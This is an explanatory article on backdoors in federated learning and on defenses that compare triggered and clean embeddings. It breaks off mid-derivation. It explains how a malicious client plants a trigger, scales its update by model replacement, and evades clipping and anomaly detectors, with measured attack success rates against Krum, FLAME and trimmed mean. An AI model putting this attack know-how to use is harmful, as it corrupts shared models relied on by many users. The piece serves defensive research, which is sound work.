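# Detecting Backdoors in Federated Learning by the Distance Between Triggered and Clean Embeddings

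## How does federated learning work, and how is a backdoor put into it?

Federated learning trains one shared machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changed parameters to a central server, which merges them into the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, which hold photos and typed messages that are useful for training but too private to collect.

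The server never sees the training data, so it cannot check what a client trained on. A malicious client can exploit this to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the shared model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a secret pattern called the trigger. The model works as before on other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the rule. One family of defenses therefore measures the distance between the model's internal representations of triggered and clean inputs.

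### One round of training

Training runs in rounds, often thousands of them. At the start of round $t$ the server holds the global model, whose parameters form one long vector $w_t$. It picks a random subset $S_t$ of the clients and sends each of them $w_t$. Client $k$ starts from there and runs ordinary gradient descent on its own examples, usually for a few passes. The result is its local model $w_{t+1}^k$. The client uploads this model, or just the difference $\Delta^k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, which is its update. The server then takes a weighted average:

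$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta^k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of examples client $k$ holds and $n$ is the total over the selected clients. The server sends out the new global model in the next round. This rule, federated averaging, is still the most widely used, according to the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025).

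The server relies on each client to report its own dataset size, $n_k$, so a malicious client can claim a huge dataset to increase its weight. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) and *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of federated backdoor attacks and defenses, therefore give each of the $m$ clients in a round the same weight, $1/m$.

Averaging is complicated by the fact that clients' data are rarely IID (independent and identically distributed), meaning random samples from one population. A phone, for example, holds what one person photographs and types. Data are non-IID when clients differ in which classes they hold or in what their inputs look like, and many researchers also count differences in quantity. Experimenters usually simulate this by dividing a public dataset unevenly among clients. Non-IID data matter for security because honest clients' updates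 then move the model in different directions, so the server cannot treat every unusual update as hostile.

### A stop sign with a sticker

The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). One dishonest party did all the training, without federation. The model sorted US traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The attacker took training images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, labeled the results "speed limit" and added them to the training set. The yellow square is the trigger, "stop" is the source class and "speed limit" is the target class.

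Two numbers describe how well such an attack works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. It averaged 89.3% over the three classes with the backdoor and 90.0% without it, a gap that nobody would notice. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs, taken from outside the target class, that the model assigns to the target class. In the notation of Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a review of backdoors spread over several clients, it is

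$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(x \oplus g) = y^* \mid y \neq y^*\right]$$

where $f$ is the model, $x \oplus g$ is input $x$ with trigger $g$ applied, $y$ is the true class and $y^*$ the target class. Gu and colleagues measured it on stop signs alone and got 90.3%. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the model read it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

The definition leaves out the target class because classifying a triggered image from that class as the target is correct. For example, a speed-limit sign with a sticker on it is still a speed-limit sign. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) tried a weak attack that was supposed to make the model classify every marked image as a "bird". The attack failed completely but still scored 10%, because a tenth of the images were birds.

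### From embedding to class scores

Each layer of a neural network turns one vector into the next. The last layer produces the class scores. The vector that the penultimate layer produces for an input is that input's embedding, $h$. In a small digit classifier that Gu and colleagues also attacked, $h$ has 512 entries, which the last layer turns into ten scores.

That last step is linear. Each class $c$ has a weight vector $v_c$ and a constant $b_c$, and its score is

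$$z_c = v_c \cdot h + b_c$$

A further function, softmax, converts the scores into probabilities without changing their order, so the class with the highest score wins. The model therefore prefers "speed limit" to "stop" exactly when

$$(v_{\text{speed}} - v_{\text{stop}}) \cdot h + (b_{\text{speed}} - b_{\text{stop}}) > 0$$

This inequality depends on the image only through $h$. The weights are fixed after training, so a sticker can change the answer only by changing the embedding.

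### What the attacker controls and what the server sees

A malicious client has far more freedom than someone who can only add bad examples to a dataset. According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker can choose the client's training data, set the training procedure (the learning rate, the number of passes, the quantity to minimize), edit the finished weights before uploading them, and change tactics from round to round. The attacker does not control the server's averaging or the honest clients. Papers differ on how many clients the attacker controls and what the attacker knows. Nguyen and colleagues assume an attacker who controls fewer than half the clients and may know the defense fully, whereas Dao and colleagues assume one who controls 10% of the clients and does not know how the server aggregates.

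The server receives the clients' updates but not their data. If the system uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, the server can recover only the sum of the updates. A defense that screens clients one by one therefore works only if the server can read each update, as Dao and colleagues assume.

The obvious attack is to add stickered stop signs to the local data and train normally. It works poorly. The malicious update counts for only $1/m$ of the average, and the global model soon forgets what little got through. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found a way around this, which they called model replacement. Suppose the attacker has trained a backdoored model $w^*$ and wants it to become the next global model. Late in training the honest updates nearly cancel one another, so with equal weights the attacker can submit

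$$\Delta = m\,(w^* - w_t)$$

Averaging divides this by $m$, and the global model lands roughly on $w^*$. (Their server took smaller steps than a plain average would, so the factor they needed was 100.)

The experiments tested model replacement on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, with 100 clients, ten of whom took part in each round. The attacker aimed to make the model classify cars with a certain feature, such as a racing stripe, as birds. A single malicious upload in one round raised the success rate to almost 100% without harming the main task, and the backdoor then faded gradually. Plain data poisoning failed to implant the backdoor in one round. With repeated attacks, an attacker controlling 1% of the clients did as well with model replacement as one controlling 20% did with data poisoning. The tests used only 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of three held-out photos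 per backdoor, but the gap between the two methods is too wide for this limitation to explain.

Model replacement multiplies an update by a large factor, which makes the update long. A server can defend against this by clipping, which means shrinking any update whose length exceeds some bound $M$. In tests by Dao and colleagues, clipping cut the success rate of a scaled attack on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to zero. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes an attack that avoids clipping. The client keeps the length of its update below $M/\beta$ during training and then multiplies the update by $\beta$, so it never exceeds the bound.

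### Defenses that compare weights

Clipping is one of many weight-based defenses, which examine only the clients' parameters or updates. These defenses start from the finding in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) that one malicious client can fully control the result if the server combines updates by any fixed weighted sum. The paper instead proposes Krum, which scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its $m - f - 2$ nearest neighbors, where $f$ is the number of malicious clients the server allows for. The server keeps only the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates instead. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyzes the trimmed mean, in which the server drops the largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. In FLAME, the server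 groups local models by the similarity of their directions and drops the outliers. It then clips the remaining models and adds random noise to their average to remove the effect of any malicious models it missed.

All of these rest on the idea that a malicious update lies apart from the honest ones. It need not. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that an attacker can simply add closeness to the training objective and minimize

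$$\alpha\, L_{\text{class}} + (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{ano}}$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ rewards accuracy on both the main task and the backdoor, $L_{\text{ano}}$ penalizes whatever the server's detector would find abnormal, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Nguyen and colleagues accept the consequence. Some backdoored models, they write, differ from honest ones in neither direction nor length, and the filter in FLAME aims only to remove those with the greatest impact, leaving the rest to the noise.

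The mathematical guarantees also allow this. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, meaning that the squared distance between its output and the honest average is at most a constant times the variance of the honest updates. With $m$ clients, of whom $f$ are malicious, no rule can push that constant below $f/(m-2f)$, which is one third when two of ten clients are malicious. The guarantee therefore allows the output to drift further from the honest average when the honest updates vary more, and non-IID data make them vary a lot.

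A backdoor may change an update's distance from the others very little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a network has 2.7 million parameters and each honest client moves every parameter by about 0.001, in directions unrelated to the other clients'. Two honest updates then lie about 2.32 apart. Suppose also that a unit in an early layer outputs 10 when the image contains a yellow square and 0 otherwise. An attacker trains honestly, then adds 0.5 to the weight connecting that unit to one entry of the embedding. This shifts the entry by 5 on signs with a yellow sticker and leaves it unchanged on clean ones. The attacker's update lies about 2.38 from an honest one, some 2% further than honest updates lie from each other. Averaging over ten clients would cut the shift to 0.5, so the attacker would have to return in later rounds or bring accomplices, but no single upload would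 stand out. In *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the server compresses the parameters into fewer dimensions before comparing them, which makes distances more reliable in general. It may not help here, because the compression keeps the directions in which clients vary most, and a small planted change may not be among them.

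The measured record is mixed. Dao and colleagues let 10% of the clients attack CIFAR-10 over 300 rounds with a fixed pattern as trigger, taking part whenever the server happened to select them. These are the results for four of the defenses:

| Defense | Attack success rate, last 30 rounds of the attack |
|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% |
| FLAME | 84.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2% |
| Krum | 5.1% |

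FLAME caught 11.5% of the malicious updates, and only 4.1% of the updates it rejected in rounds with an attacker were malicious. Multi-Krum did well, but it was given the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server wouldn't know. Krum did well without that information. But when the malicious clients all sent scaled-up updates in the same round, those updates were so close to one another that Krum tended to select them, and the attack succeeded 75.8% of the time. Comparing weights therefore stops some attacks, but it cannot establish that an ordinary-looking update is harmless.

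Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *FLARE* that two models with nearly the same parameters can behave very differently, which is a reason to look at their embeddings. They fed a few inputs through each client's model and found that the embeddings of poisoned models differed from those of honest ones even where the parameters stayed close. This method requires the server to have some inputs. Dao and colleagues object that keeping clean data on the server contradicts the privacy promise of federated learning. Wang and colleagues need only about ten examples, which they would get from a trusted client willing to share them.

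## What is the embedding distance, and how is it calculated?

The embedding distance measures how far a trigger moves the embeddings inside one model. To calculate it, a researcher takes $n$ clean inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, makes a copy of each with the trigger $g$ applied, and runs both sets through the model. If $h(x)$ is the embedding of input $x$, the two mean embeddings and the distance between them are

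$$\mu_C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n h(x_i), \qquad \mu_T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n h(x_i \oplus g), \qquad D = \lVert \mu_T - \mu_C \rVert$$

where the double bars stand for ordinary (Euclidean) length. The calculation requires the trigger. Researchers who test their own attacks have it, but a server facing an unknown attacker usually doesn't and must estimate the distance or find a substitute.

Here is an example with invented embeddings of only two entries. Four clean stop signs have the embeddings (2,0), (4,0), (3,1) and (3,−1). With a yellow sticker, the same four signs have the embeddings (0,4), (0,2), (1,3) and (−1,3). The means are (3,0) and (0,3), so $D = \sqrt{3^2 + 3^2} = 4.24$.

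Whether 4.24 is a lot depends on how much clean stop signs differ from one another. Their root-mean-square spread is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \lVert h(x_i) - \mu_C \rVert^2}$$

Each clean sign lies at distance 1 from the mean, so $s = 1$ and the trigger moves the mean by 4.24 spreads. If the spread were 5, the same shift would be 0.85 spreads and the two groups would overlap heavily. Dividing by $s$ also removes the effect of the embeddings' scale, which is arbitrary. Doubling every embedding and halving the last layer's weights would leave all class scores unchanged, but it would double $D$. The ratio $D/s$ would stay the same.

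### Which inputs to compare

Papers that report a distance between triggered and clean embeddings do not all mean $D$. Suppose clean speed-limit signs, the target class, have a mean embedding of (0,3.5). The same data then yield quite different numbers:

| Comparison | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean of triggered stop signs to mean of clean stop signs | 4.24 |
| Average distance from each stop sign to its own triggered copy | 4.36 |
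| Mean of triggered stop signs to mean of clean speed-limit signs | 0.50 |
| Mean of triggered stop signs to mean of an equal mix of both clean classes | 1.95 |

As the model learns the backdoor, the embeddings of triggered stop signs typically move away from those of clean stop signs (the source class) and toward those of speed-limit signs (the target class). A small distance can therefore mean a failed backdoor if it is measured to the source class, or a thorough one if it is measured to the target class. Mixing the two classes in the clean set makes these cases harder to tell apart, and the distance then also depends on how many signs of each class the set contains.

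Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, measured ten backdoor attacks on image classifiers, without federation, and used the target class as the reference. For each source class $p$ they computed

$$\frac{S(B_t) + S(P_p)}{\lVert \mu_{B_t} - \mu_{P_p} \rVert}$$

Here $B_t$ is the set of clean embeddings of the target class, $P_p$ is the set of triggered embeddings from class $p$, and $S$ is the average distance of a set's members from their mean. The final score is the average over the source classes. It is the inverse of a normalized distance, so a high value means that the triggered embeddings are close to the target class relative to the spread of the two sets. If the speed-limit signs also have a spread of 1, the example gives $(1+1)/0.5 = 4$.

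Treating each source class separately matters because triggered inputs can stay grouped by their original class. Tajalli and colleagues saw this grouping with WaNet, an attack that uses slight image warping as its trigger. Pooling the groups would inflate the spread of the triggered set and hide how close each group is to the target class. On CIFAR-10, with 0.3% of the training images poisoned, the measure was 0.63 for a simple sticker trigger and 3.42 for an attack designed to make triggered embeddings resemble clean ones.

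The researchers calculated those figures after using t-SNE, a plotting method that does not preserve distances, to reduce the embeddings from 512 entries to two. When they repeated the calculation on the raw embeddings, the ranking of the attacks correlated only moderately with the t-SNE ranking on two datasets (0.52 and 0.53) and more strongly on a third (0.84). Distances measured after t-SNE are therefore a poor substitute for distances between the raw embeddings.

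The second row of the table compares each input with its own triggered copy:

$$D_{\text{pair}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \lVert h(x_i \oplus g) - h(x_i) \rVert$$

The four stop signs move by 4.47, 4.47, 2.83 and 5.66. The average of these distances, $D_{\text{pair}}$, can never be smaller than $D$, because movements in opposite directions cancel in a mean embedding but not in an average of lengths. If a trigger pushed half the signs 3 units to the left and half 3 units to the right, $D$ would be 0 and $D_{\text{pair}}$ would be 3. A trigger that swapped the embeddings of two signs would also give a positive $D_{\text{pair}}$, even though the triggered and clean sets were identical. $D_{\text{pair}}$ measures how sensitive the model is to the trigger. $D$ is closer to measuring how far apart the two sets are, and a defense needs that separation to sort triggered inputs from clean ones.

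### Length, angle and layer

Some researchers compare directions instead of positions. The cosine distance between the two means is

$$D_{\cos} = 1 - \frac{\mu_T \cdot \mu_C}{\lVert \mu_T \rVert\, \lVert \mu_C \rVert}$$

In the example, the mean embeddings of the triggered and clean stop signs are at right angles, so their cosine distance is 1. The mean embeddings of the triggered stop signs and the speed-limit signs point in the same direction, so their cosine distance is 0, even though the means are 0.5 apart.

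Doubling every embedding leaves the cosine distance unchanged, which is an advantage over $D$. But the cosine distance can change when every embedding is shifted by the same amount. If we add 10 to both entries of every embedding, we can adjust the last layer's constants $b_c$ so that the model classifies exactly as before. $D$ is still 4.24, but the cosine distance between triggered and clean stop signs falls from 1 to 0.03. This matters in practice because many networks replace negative numbers in the penultimate layer with zero, which gives all embeddings a shared positive offset. Subtracting the average of all clean embeddings from each embedding before calculating the cosine distance largely avoids the problem.

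The penultimate layer is the usual place to measure because only a linear step separates it from the class scores. Early layers are less informative because almost any network will respond to a bright yellow square there, with or without a backdoor. Measurements at a single layer can still mislead if they are averaged over channels, the parallel feature maps that a convolutional layer produces. One of the attacks that Tajalli and colleagues tested, DFBA, edits a trained model directly and routes the backdoor through one channel per layer. They calculated the paired average for each channel of the last convolutional layer. On CIFAR-10, the largest value was 413 for DFBA and at most 14.3 for any other attack. They also calculated a score that combined each channel's response to the trigger with its influence on later layers, then averaged over all channels. This score was only 10.2 for DFBA,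 below the 16.2 for a plain sticker attack, because averaging diluted the one channel that carried the backdoor. Euclidean distance is less prone to this because it squares the change in each entry before adding, so a single large change counts heavily.

### When the means are equal

Suppose the clean embeddings are (−1,0) and (1,0), and the triggered embeddings are (0,−1) and (0,1). Both sets have the mean (0,0), so $D = 0$ even though the embeddings differ. Both also have a spread of 1, so comparing spreads would not reveal the difference either. Something similar can happen when triggered inputs from two source classes move in opposite directions.

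Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can register such differences. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2008), in *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem*, built it on a kernel, a function $k(a,b)$ that scores how similar two vectors are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(a,b) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert a-b \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which equals 1 for identical vectors and falls toward 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $\sigma$. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$,

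$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}\left[k(a,a')\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[k(b,b')\right] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[k(a,b)\right]$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $b$ and $b'$ are independent draws from $Q$. The formula adds up the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets.

A kernel implicitly turns each vector into a list of features, which can be much longer than the vector, and MMD is the distance between the average lists. With the linear kernel $k(a,b) = a \cdot b$, the list is the vector itself, so MMD reduces to $D$ and has the same weakness. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) notes that MMD can distinguish any two different distributions with a Gaussian kernel, but not with a linear one. Gretton and colleagues illustrate this with a normal distribution and a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and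 heavier tails. MMD told the two apart even though they had the same mean and variance.

For the four points above, with $\sigma = 1$, the average similarity is 0.568 within each set and 0.368 between the two sets. So $\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 0.568 + 0.568 - 2(0.368) = 0.40$, and MMD is 0.63.

That calculation counts each point's similarity to itself, which is always 1 and pushes the estimate upward in small samples. An unbiased version omits these self-comparisons. On the same four points it gives −0.47. A true squared distance can't be negative, so two points per set are too few for a reliable estimate. Wang and colleagues use the unbiased version in FLARE.

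With a Gaussian kernel, MMD also nears its maximum once two groups barely overlap, and then no longer indicates how far apart they are. In the stop-sign example with $\sigma = 1$, MMD between the clean and triggered signs is 0.964, and it would be only 0.967 if the triggered group were ten times as far away. Researchers therefore need to choose $\sigma$ on the scale of the distances they expect and keep it fixed when they compare models.

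The Wasserstein distance has no such ceiling. It is the least distance, on average, that one would have to move the points of one set to turn it into the other. Finding the best way to move them is laborious in many dimensions but easy on a line, where it suffices to sort both sets and match the smallest with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on. The sliced Wasserstein distance exploits this. It projects both sets onto a line in a random direction, calculates the distance there, and averages over many directions:

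$$SW_2^2(A,B) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[W_2^2(\theta \cdot A,\ \theta \cdot B)\right] \approx \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_{(i)}^{l} - b_{(i)}^{l}\right)^2$$

Here $\theta$ is a random direction of length 1, $L$ is the number of directions, and $a_{(i)}^{l}$ and $b_{(i)}^{l}$ are the $i$-th smallest projections of the two sets onto direction $l$. *Distribution Steering via Sliced Optimal Transport Control* (2026) states the general form with quantile functions. For two samples of equal size, these quantile functions are the sorted values.

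In the equal-means example, projecting the two sets onto a horizontal line gives {−1, 1} and {0, 0}, which are 1 apart. On a diagonal line, the projections coincide. The squared distance averaged over all directions is $1 - 2/\pi \approx 0.36$, so the sliced Wasserstein distance is its square root, about 0.60.

The computation needed for the sliced distance grows only slightly faster than the number of inputs, and the error from using only $L$ directions shrinks as $1/\sqrt{L}$ (Nguyen, 2025, *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport*). The distance depends on $d$, the number of entries in the embedding. If a trigger shifts the whole set by a distance $D$ without changing its shape, the sliced distance is $D/\sqrt{d}$. The triggered stop signs are a shifted copy of the clean ones, so in two dimensions their sliced distance is $4.24/\sqrt{2} = 3$. In 512 dimensions the same shift would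 give 0.19, because most random directions are almost perpendicular to it. The distance still allows comparisons between models with the same architecture, but a few dozen directions give a noisy estimate. With 200, the typical error in the squared distance is about 10% for a pure shift. Tajalli and colleagues use a variant that projects onto directions that help to separate the classes, rather than random ones.

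### Which model to measure in

In each round, we can calculate the distance in the global model $w_t$, client $k$'s local model $w_{t+1}^k$ or the new global model $w_{t+1}$. We write $D(w)$ for the distance in model $w$, always calculated with the same inputs and trigger.

Measuring the distance in each local model lets the server attribute a backdoor to a client and exclude that client before averaging. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) describes such a defense, in which the server uses a small clean test set to check the local models. Measuring the distance in the new global model shows the effect on the model that users receive. This distance can be much smaller than the one in a malicious client's local model, because averaging dilutes a shift that only one client planted, so a small global distance does not rule out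 a malicious client. Under secure aggregation, the server can measure the distance only in the global models.

The global model from before the round is useful as a baseline. Some triggers look odd to any network. Suppose a small sticker moves the mean embedding by 0.5 in $w_t$ and by 4.24 in a client's local model, while a heavy noise pattern moves it by 3.90 in $w_t$ and by 4.24 in the local model. The local distances are identical, but the client's training added 3.74 in the case of the sticker and only 0.34 in the case of the noise. The change

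$$\Delta D_k = D(w_{t+1}^k) - D(w_t)$$

separates what the model learned during the round from how strange the trigger already looked.

Tajalli and colleagues make the same correction with a ratio. For each channel, they divide the trigger's average effect in the backdoored model by its effect in a benign model trained on the same data, so that a large trigger does not by itself produce a large score. A server has no such benign model for each client, and $w_t$ is the closest available substitute. It is imperfect because it already contains any backdoor that an attacker planted in an earlier round. A client that only preserves that backdoor will show a change close to zero, so it makes sense to look at $D$ as well as $\Delta D_k$.

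Subtracting one length from another also discards direction. Suppose the trigger shifts the mean embedding by (3,3) in $w_t$ and by (−3,3) in the local model. Both shifts have length 4.24, so $\Delta D_k = 0$, although the trigger now pushes inputs somewhere else entirely. Comparing the shifts as vectors avoids this:

$$\left\lVert \left(\mu_T - \mu_C\right)_{w_{t+1}^k} - \left(\mu_T - \mu_C\right)_{w_t} \right\rVert$$

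which here equals 6. Such a comparison makes sense only if a given entry of the embedding plays the same role in both models. In federated learning this is a reasonable assumption, because every local model starts from $w_t$. Wang and colleagues argue that the last-layer weights of two clients should be very similar for the same reason, as the clients share a starting point and take only a few training steps. *EmInspector* (2024), which deals with clients that train without labels, likewise plots embeddings from 40 benign local models, 10 backdoored ones and the current global model in a single space. Two networks trained from different random starting points may store the same features in different entries, and then only the lengths are comparable.

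### The problem of many dimensions

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, argue that Euclidean distance "becomes meaningless in high dimensions". They cite a theorem about the relative contrast of a set of points,

$$\frac{D_{\max} - D_{\min}}{D_{\min}}$$

where $D_{\max}$ and $D_{\min}$ are the distances from the origin to the farthest and the nearest point. If the lengths of the vectors vary less and less, relative to their average, as the number of dimensions $d$ grows, this contrast tends to zero. Every point then lies about equally far away, and distance no longer distinguishes between them.

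They propose Manhattan distance instead, which is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding entries. They show that the gap $D_{\max} - D_{\min}$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$ under Manhattan distance but stays roughly constant under Euclidean distance. This comparison overstates the advantage of Manhattan distance, because Manhattan distances themselves grow in proportion to $d$, while Euclidean distances grow in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$. If the entries behave like independent noise, the relative contrast shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$ under both. Their defense worked well in tests, holding the backdoor's accuracy to 3.06% against the attack they considered hardest. But it combines Manhattan, Euclidean and cosine measures, so the result does not depend on the theoretical argument for Manhattan distance.

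The finding also concerned model parameters and updates, not embeddings. Parameter vectors often have millions of entries, whereas Wang and colleagues use embeddings with 128 entries and Tajalli and colleagues use embeddings with 512. The theorem's condition is less likely to hold for embeddings. It typically holds when many entries vary independently, but a trained classifier groups its embeddings by class, and they tend to vary mostly along a few directions.

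A milder form of the problem remains because the spread $s$ adds up the variation in all entries, including those the trigger doesn't change. Suppose each of 512 entries varies independently among clean stop signs with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that $s = 0.5\sqrt{512} = 11.3$. A trigger that shifts one entry by 5 moves it by ten standard deviations, which is easy to detect in that entry, but $D/s$ is only 0.44.

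Sampling error can also separate the two means. If a researcher compares ten triggered signs with ten different clean signs, the means will lie about 5.1 apart by chance alone, which is as far as the trigger moves them. Using the same ten signs in both sets removes this error, because the difference between the means is then the average of ten before-and-after differences, and variation between signs cancels out.

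Another remedy is to scale each direction by its own variation. This gives the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D_M = \sqrt{(\mu_T - \mu_C)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\mu_T - \mu_C)}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings within a class. In the example it equals 10, so the shifted entry stands out again. Gretton and colleagues mention a version of MMD with the same kind of scaling. The difficulty is estimating $\Sigma$. With 512 entries, the matrix has no inverse unless the researcher has more than 512 inputs, and a server with ten would have to settle for scaling each entry separately or for some other simplification.

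MMD has the same problem. A Gaussian kernel depends on the Euclidean distance between individual embeddings. In this example, the embeddings of two clean signs are about 16.0 apart, and those of a clean sign and a different, triggered sign are about 16.8 apart. The kernel gives the two pairs similar scores, so detecting the difference takes many inputs. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) examines this loss of sensitivity.

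## Why does a backdoor change the embeddings, and how small can the change be?

Researchers first compared the embeddings of poisoned and clean inputs in centralized training, where one party holds all the data. In this setting, the defender has a training set from an untrusted source and suspects that some examples carry a trigger and a false label. The defender does not know the trigger, but the training set contains every poisoned example.

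Two methods from 2018 start from this position. Both train a model on the suspect data, collect the embeddings, and check each label for a group of examples whose embeddings are separate from the rest. Among the images labeled "speed limit", for example, such a group might be stop signs with yellow stickers.

### Searching for a second group

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, compress each embedding to ten numbers and use k-means to split each label's embeddings into two clusters. K-means returns two clusters even when no examples are poisoned, so the defender still has to judge them. One way is to compare their sizes. When 15% of a label's examples were poisoned, the split was usually 85 to 15, while clean labels split more evenly, at worst 70 to 30. A more reliable test is to retrain the model without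 one of the clusters and then use the new model to classify the images in that cluster. If most of them are assigned to a single class other than their label, they are probably poisoned.

When 10% of each class in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, was poisoned, the clustering sorted 99.97% of the images correctly. The same procedure on raw pixels sorted only 58.6% correctly, so the network had separated two groups that were hard to distinguish as images.

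Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction instead of clusters. For each label, they calculate the mean embedding $\mu$ and the direction $u$ (of length 1) in which the embeddings vary most. Each example gets the score

$$\tau_i = \big((h(x_i) - \mu) \cdot u\big)^2$$

The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores and retrains. The method works because a small, distant group increases the spread of the embeddings in its direction, so $u$ tends to point toward it. Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate the two groups almost completely if the group means are at least $\sigma\sqrt{6/\varepsilon}$ apart, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share and $\sigma$ is the largest standard deviation of either group in any direction.

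This condition is stricter than it needs to be. In one experiment, they added 500 photos of planes, each with one altered pixel and the label "bird", to the 5,000 bird photos in CIFAR-10. This moved the overall mean embedding by 6.19, which implies that the planes' mean embedding was about 68 from the birds'. That is at most about four standard deviations of the birds' embeddings, while the theorem requires eight. Even so, the method removed all but 7 of the 500 planes, and retraining cut the attack success rate from 89.8% to 1.5%, compared with 1.2% for a model trained without the altered photos. Researchers still use the method, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of computer code.

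Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, gave a name to what the two methods share. The latent separability assumption holds that poisoned and clean examples of the target class form separate clusters in embedding space, while the examples of any other class form only one. They found visible separation in all six established attacks they tested on CIFAR-10, with 150 poisoned images each. The 2018 methods did not always find it:

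| Method | Poisoned images removed, sticker trigger | Poisoned images removed, faint overlay trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 100% | 0% |
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% | 53.8% |
| SPECTRE (2021) | 100% | 96.4% |

SPECTRE refines spectral signatures by estimating the covariance of the clean embeddings with a method that a few outliers cannot distort. It succeeded with the overlay, which shows that the two groups were separate even where activation clustering missed them. Ordinary attacks tend to produce this separation, but Qi and colleagues also designed attacks that largely suppress it.

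A federated server cannot run these methods directly, because it has no training examples to sort. In *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) have each client average the embeddings of its own examples of the suspected target class and send the server only the average. The server then uses SPECTRE to discard clients whose averages are outliers. This assumes that malicious clients calculate their averages honestly, for instance because trusted hardware forces them to. With 3% of clients malicious, every existing defense they tried missed a little poison in each round, and the backdoor eventually got through over 12,000 rounds. Because filtering alone was not enough, they also train a second model on the filtered clients and stop its training early.

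### Why training pulls the groups apart

Tran and colleagues explain that a network learns to amplify whatever predicts the label, and in poisoned data the trigger predicts the label almost perfectly. Qi and colleagues add that the sticker has little to do with the features that identify a real speed-limit sign. The network can learn the sticker as a separate shortcut, in which case training doesn't require it to represent stop signs with stickers and real speed-limit signs alike. Chen and colleagues point out that a stop sign with a sticker still looks like a stop sign, and the network has to keep recognizing stop signs. In their plots, poisoned embeddings lay close to those of the source class.

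*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyzes amplification in a model simple enough to solve exactly. It compares a linear classifier, which cannot learn new features, with a single neuron that can also respond to the square of one learned feature. In the linear classifier, the trigger works only by shifting the mean of the poisoned examples. If the attacker poisons 100 times fewer examples, the trigger must be ten times stronger to succeed equally often. With the learned feature, it needs to be only about three times stronger, because the neuron learns to detect the trigger. On simulated data modeled on handwritten 3s and 8s, with 1% of the source class poisoned, the same trigger succeeded 97% of the time with the learned feature and 15% without it.

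The analysis assumes that the feature lines up perfectly with the trigger. Training the feature by gradient descent instead gave an overlap of 60% to 95% of the maximum, so the assumption is optimistic but not far off. The result suggests that a faint trigger can still produce a large embedding distance, because training can amplify the effect of a barely visible change in the image.

### The smallest shift that changes the class

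All this explains why backdoors usually move embeddings a long way. Geometry determines the minimum distance they must move them. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) calculates the smallest change to an input that makes a linear classifier switch from one class to another. The size of that change is the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The paper studies small changes to images rather than backdoors, but the same formula applies because the last layer of a network is a linear classifier whose input is the embedding.

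Take a clean stop sign $x$ that the model classifies correctly. Its margin is the lead of the source class over the target class:

$$m = z_{\text{source}} - z_{\text{target}}$$

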